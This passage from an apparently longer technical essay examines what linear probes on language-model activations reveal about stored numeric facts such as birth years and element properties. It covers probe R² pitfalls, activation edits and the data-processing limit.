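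Large shifts are more likely than swaps to create activations unlike any that ordinary text produces. By the definition of φ(z), an edit of 100 φ(z) is about 100 times as large as the average difference it is meant to imitate. Zhu and colleagues' edits also accumulate, since the residual stream carries all six pushes forward. A sensible answer after such an edit shows that the model can still produce a year or a sum, but not that the activation is a normal one. The evidence would be more convincing if smaller edits moved the answer by proportionally smaller amounts.

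An edit may also leave the answer unchanged even though the model uses the direction. Other layers can restore the original value, or the model may store copies of it at several tokens. Zhu and colleagues had to edit several consecutive layers to change the sums reliably. An unchanged answer after one edit at one token is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the value.

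## Where the value comes from and why a linear map can read it

Interventions test how later layers use a direction, not how the value got into the activation. A probe can recover a number with a high R² in three situations. The model's weights may associate the number with a name (a stored value). The model may work it out from other numbers as it reads, as Llama 3.1 8B does with the difference between two terms of a sequence (a computed value). Or the activation may contain only related facts, such as a person's nationality, era and profession, from which the probe calculates a number that the model never forms (an implied value).

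### A birth year from a century and an occupation

Suppose a dataset contains people born between 1500 and 1999, with the same number born in every year, and a model's activations encode only each person's century of birth and occupation. Half of the people in each century have occupations that were dying out, and their average birth year is 10 years before the middle of the century. The other half have occupations that were spreading, and their average is 10 years after it. The best linear probe is then approximately

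ŷ = 1550c₁₆ + 1650c₁₇ + 1750c₁₈ + 1850c₁₉ + 1950c₂₀ + 10s

where c₂₀ is 1 for people born in the 1900s and 0 for everyone else, the other c's work in the same way, and s is 1 for a spreading occupation and −1 for a dying one. If philosophy was dying out in the twentieth century, the prediction for Karl Popper is 1950 − 10, or 1940, which is 38 years too late. The typical error is 27 years, yet the R² over the whole dataset is 0.965.

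The model in this example contains no birth years. The numbers come from the labels, as with the latitude probe that identifies only countries. A linear map can therefore read an implied value even if the activations contain nothing like a number line.

The result depends heavily on the range of years, as the table shows.

| What the activation encodes | R², born 1500–1999 | R², born 1900–1999 |
|---|---|---|
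| Century | 0.960 | 0 |
| Century and occupation | 0.965 | 0.12 |
| Which half of which century | 0.990 | 0.75 |

Emneby and colleagues used only people born in the 1900s, so their probes could not benefit from recognising the century. But their ridge probe's R² on the training data was 0.75, which a probe would reach by just placing everyone in the correct half of the century. Facts about a person's career could often identify that half, since few silent-film stars were born after 1950 and few rappers before it. The swaps in Llama-2-7B don't rule this out, because changing a person's apparent era would also change the stated decade.

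Llama-2-13B outputs 1902 when asked for Popper's birth year, so its weights must store the exact year in some form. But the activation at his name might not contain the exact year. It might only identify him, with later layers supplying the year.

### How a stored fact reaches the activation

The model has to assemble even a stored value as it reads, because a name usually spans several tokens. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence from earlier experiments that feed-forward layers add many of a person's attributes to the activation at the end of the name. This lookup depends mostly on the name, not on the text before it. The model separately carries the question's topic to the last token of the prompt, where attention heads extract the requested attribute. This account fits the rise in probe scores through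 the first half of Llama-2's layers.

The lookup can also retrieve facts about a different person or organization. When Rohweder and colleagues examined what a model was ready to output about the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top result was a fragment of "whistleblowing", apparently because a law firm of that name is known for the subject. For the actor Barry Sobel, the results fitted the rabbi Henry Sobel. The last few tokens of a name seem to dominate the lookup. A birth-year probe on such a name could accurately decode a stored year that belongs to someone else, and this would count as an error in its score.

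### Five properties of chemical elements

Chemical elements are a convenient test case because each has several exact, well-documented numbers. Lei and Cooper (*The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, 2025) probed Llama models for five of these: atomic number, atomic mass, electronegativity, group (the element's column in the periodic table) and period (its row). They put the first 50 elements into 11 sentence templates, such as "The atomic number of Mg is", and took the activation at the last token. At every layer they fitted a linear support vector regression, a linear probe that ignores small errors and penalises large weights.

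R² was already high in the middle layers and was also high at the last one. But when Lei and Cooper applied the output step of Llama 3 8B to each layer's activation for magnesium, the atomic number "12" became a likely next token only in the late layers.

The wording of the prompt mattered in the late layers too. After a question such as "What is the group of Mg?", the next token is usually a word like "The", not the number. R² for group was much lower after such questions than after unfinished sentences, especially in the smaller models. A probe fitted to late layers therefore partly measures whether the model is about to write the value.

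Lei and Cooper also fitted probes for an element's group to activations from prompts that asked for its atomic number. Through the middle layers, these probes did as well as those fitted to prompts about group, but in the later layers they did much worse. They conclude that the middle layers recall related facts that the prompt does not mention.

A simpler explanation for the good scores could be that the probe acts as a lookup table for the elements. The paper describes five-fold cross-validation on activations from all the templates but doesn't mention keeping each element's 11 prompts together. If the folds were random, practically every test prompt had other prompts about the same element in the training data. Holding out whole elements would rule out this explanation.

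The five properties are also correlated with one another. Atomic mass is almost proportional to atomic number, so across the first 50 elements a linear function of one predicts the other with an R² above 0.99. A linear function of atomic number predicts the period with an R² of 0.89. Linear probes could therefore predict three of the five properties well even if a model stored only atomic numbers. These correlations may also partly explain why, in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 70B, the weights of probes for different properties pointed in similar directions.

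Unlike atomic number, group repeats. Lithium, sodium and potassium have atomic numbers 3, 11 and 19 but are all in group 1. Lei and Cooper tested whether the model combines the two properties in a spiral, with atomic number as the height and group as the angle. For each element, they calculated an activation from its position on the spiral and the activations of the other elements, and inserted it at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 70B. The model then gave an atomic number within 2 of the correct one for 70% of elements, compared with 38% when they used a straight line for atomic number alone and 20% when they shuffled the spiral's angles. However, the line had a higher R² than the spiral (0.89 against 0.76). The line produced more small errors, and the spiral probably produced a few large ones.

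### Why the score for elements stays below 1

Lei and Cooper argue that R² cannot reach 1 even for a perfectly trained model. To write "12", the last layer has to produce an activation that gives the token "12" the highest score, but the activations for successive numbers need not be evenly spaced along a line. They estimated the ideal last-layer activation for each number from 1 to 50 by inverting the model's output matrix, then fitted a linear regression from these activations to the numbers. Its R² was 0.98, which they treat as the limit.

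This explains why a probe might fall short, but it is not a strict limit. OLS could normally fit as few as 50 numbers exactly, so the 0.98 probably depends on the fitting method, as Lei and Cooper allow. The argument also applies only to the last layer. A middle layer does not have to produce a token, so it could encode atomic number along an exact line.

### Linear maps inside the model

One explanation for the success of linear probes is that the model reads its own activations with linear maps. An attention head multiplies an activation by a matrix before adding the result to another token's activation, and the output step multiplies the last activation by a matrix to score every possible next token. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) turn this into a theorem. Suppose one of these maps can recover a feature from the activation a in every context, so that

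w·a = g(feature)

for a fixed vector w and some function g. Two contexts with the same value of the feature must then give the same w·a, so their activations can differ only in directions at right angles to w. The information that this map reads therefore lies along the same direction in every context.

The theorem assumes that a linear map can recover the feature, so it can't explain why that is possible. It shows that if a feature is linearly readable in all contexts, it is readable in the same way in each. The theorem also allows g to be any function. For a birth year, g could be the logarithm of the year or could depend only on its last digit, so a linear probe for the year itself might do badly.

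The output step does not require numbers to lie on a line either. To write a digit, a model only needs to give the correct digit the highest of ten scores. It can do this with digits arranged in a circle, although a linear probe reads their values poorly. Feed-forward layers, which are nonlinear, could also use values that no linear probe can read.

Saurez and colleagues tested the role of the output step by training a small transformer on division modulo 97 with a small neural network in place of the linear output step. The model answered about 95% of new problems correctly, but in a typical run a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20% right. The probe succeeded in runs where the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle. So a model with a nonlinear output step can solve the task without making its answers linearly readable. The probe treats the answers as 97 separate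 classes, so its accuracy does not measure whether it can read a scale.

The paper's other tests use categories such as countries, animals and emotions rather than numeric attributes such as age or height. In Llama 3 8B, for instance, the vector for a word like "France" was usually closer to the average for sentences alluding to France than to the averages for other countries. This was true of 86% to 98% of attention heads on four datasets.

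### Names as bundles of attributes

A second explanation concerns how models store facts. In the older picture, a feed-forward layer works like a table that recognises a name and a question and outputs the answer. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, describe an alternative in which the answers are part of the name's own vector. If a person has R attributes, the vector is

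x = (v₁, v₂, …, v_R)

where each block v is a code for one answer, such as a birthplace or an occupation. The feed-forward layer then only has to select the block that the question asks for. A linear probe can read any attribute, because each one has its own part of the vector.

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that for N names with R attributes each, this requires at most 6R log₂N + 1 vector entries, which is 1,153 for 4,096 names with 16 attributes each. They then trained one-layer transformers on the same number of random facts. The models memorised all the facts with 128-entry vectors when training could adjust the name vectors, but needed 512 entries when the name vectors stayed fixed at random values. With adjustable vectors, a linear map for each attribute also recovered the answers for names not used to fit the map. Because the facts were random, the decoded answers must have been stored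 rather than inferred from other attributes.

In this theory, however, the answers are arbitrary symbols. The codes for 1902 and 1903 need not be more similar than the codes for 1902 and 1975, yet a numeric probe could still do well on them. With 4,096 possible answers, each code has 72 entries. Suppose 100 birth years have random codes of this length. A linear function of 72 entries can explain about 72/99 of the variance in any 100 labels, so a birth-year probe would have an R² of about 0.73 on new people, even though the codes contain no information about order. The probe would fail on years that were left out of its training data. Geometric storage can therefore explain why stored numbers are linearly decodable without implying that the model places them on a scale.

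Ravfogel and colleagues also fitted linear maps to the activations of five pretrained models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-14B. Their 42 attributes include the heights, floor counts and completion years of buildings. But the maps had to pick the answer's first token from the whole vocabulary, so the test treats numbers as words and gives no credit for a close value. For a building 324 metres high, the first token might be "324" or just "3", depending on the tokenizer. If it is "324", an answer of 323 counts as no better than 12. At the best layer, the correct token ranked first for 37% to 59% of buildings, averaged over nine attributes that include the architect and location as well as numeric attributes.

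### How readily a name evokes the answer

Linear readability varies a great deal between kinds of fact. Rohweder and colleagues measured it in the open model OLMo-3-7B. For each relation, such as a country's capital, they used eight examples to build one linear map that approximates everything the model does between the end of a name and its answer. The map gave the same next token as the model 87.5% of the time for the capitals of countries, but 7.5% of the time for people's fathers.

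They suggest that the difference depends on what the model associates with the name. To measure this, they put each name in the phrase "{} is known for" and used a linear approximation to rank tokens by how ready the model was to produce them. Although this procedure used no information about the relation, the rank of the model's later answer predicted how well the linear map for that relation would work, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. In six other models the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. In three of those six, a simpler ranking that applies the output step directly to the name's activation predicted the results better, though in one of the three the difference was negligible.

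Only two of the 28 relations have numeric answers, and they fit the explanation badly. The linear map matched the model's answer for 74% of US presidents' birth years and 79% of their election years. But with "is known for", the correct token typically ranked about 28,000th in the vocabulary for birth years and about 2,800th for election years. The correct token for a person's mother ranked slightly better than the one for a president's birth year, but the map was right for only 7% of mothers.

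The map may work better for presidents' birth years than the ranking predicted because there are few possible answers. The tokenizer splits 1743 into "174" and "3", and the score counts only the first part, so the map only has to find the decade. Birth years between 1732 and 1961 have at most 24 different first tokens. Rohweder and colleagues found that the map also beat the ranking's prediction for other relations with few possible answers, such as the gender of a name.

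The year relations at first scored perfectly because the tokenizer put a separate space token before each number, and both the map and the model predicted that space. Including these false scores would have lowered the main correlation from 0.74 to 0.42. Even after the correction, the test checks the next token, not the size of the error in years.

### How often the training text states the fact

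How readily a name evokes a fact in a model may in turn depend on how often the two appeared together in its training text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as "Miles Davis" and "trumpet", appeared in the same stretch of that text. They studied 25 relations in two versions of OLMo and the older GPT-J. They fitted linear maps much like those of Rohweder and colleagues, and scored each map by how often an edit based on it changed the model's answer to the intended one.

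In the OLMo models, the logarithm of the average count correlated with this score at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the name alone. The average score exceeded 0.9 for relations whose pairs appeared together in the training text more than about 1,100 times for GPT-J, 2,000 for OLMo-7B and 4,400 for OLMo-1B. The relationship was similar early and late in training, so the number of exposures seems to matter more than when they occur.

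A model can also learn facts that no single linear map captures. OLMo-7B named the correct constellation for 84% of stars when given a few examples, but 44% of edits worked. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average.

These correlations are across relations, and frequent facts may differ from rare ones in other ways. The direct test would be to retrain the models with some facts made more or less common, which Merullo and colleagues could not do. Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker correlation of 0.46 between joint frequency and their own score in OLMo-3-7B. The frequency of the answer alone correlated more strongly, at 0.57, and the frequency of the name hardly mattered. The two studies used different models and scored the maps differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

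Merullo and colleagues also tested presidents' birth and election years, again scored as tokens. No study appears to have compared the R² of a numeric probe with how often names and numbers occur together in the training text. Such counts would be harder to interpret than those for musicians and instruments, because "1902" can occur near "Karl Popper" for many reasons besides his birth. A probe might also be able to estimate his birth year if the training text never states it but often mentions him alongside his contemporaries. The frequency of those related facts would then matter more than the frequency of the number.

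### What processing cannot add

A basic result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what an activation can contain. A model calculates each activation from the prompt and its weights, so

I(value; activation) ≤ I(value; prompt and weights)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The weights in turn depend on the training text. If neither the prompt nor the training text contains any trace of a person's net worth, no layer can produce it and no probe can recover it, however accurate the probe is for other people.

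The limit applies to information, which can fall while linear readability rises. For example, the digits of two numbers in a prompt fully determine their sum before the first layer, so computing the sum adds no information about it. A linear probe might still predict the sum poorly from the digits' input vectors and well from a later activation. When the model recalls a value, layers can add information from their weights, and attention can bring together the parts of a name. A rise in R² from one layer to the next may therefore come from retrieving information, moving it between tokens, or changing its format, and R² alone is not enough to distinguish these causes.

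Language models are unlikely to lack the capacity to store birth years. Specifying one year out of 100 takes about 6.6 bits (log₂100), so the 8,000 birth years in Emneby and colleagues' data take about 53,000 bits. Ravfogel and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that language models can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the years would need fewer than 30,000 of Llama-2-7B's 7 billion parameters. A more likely limit is that the training text didn't state a person's birth year often enough for the model to learn it.

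A high R² also requires much less information than exact recall. In the earlier example, one bit identifying the correct half of the century is enough for an R² of 0.75, because the actual years come from the training labels, which don't count toward the limit on the activation.
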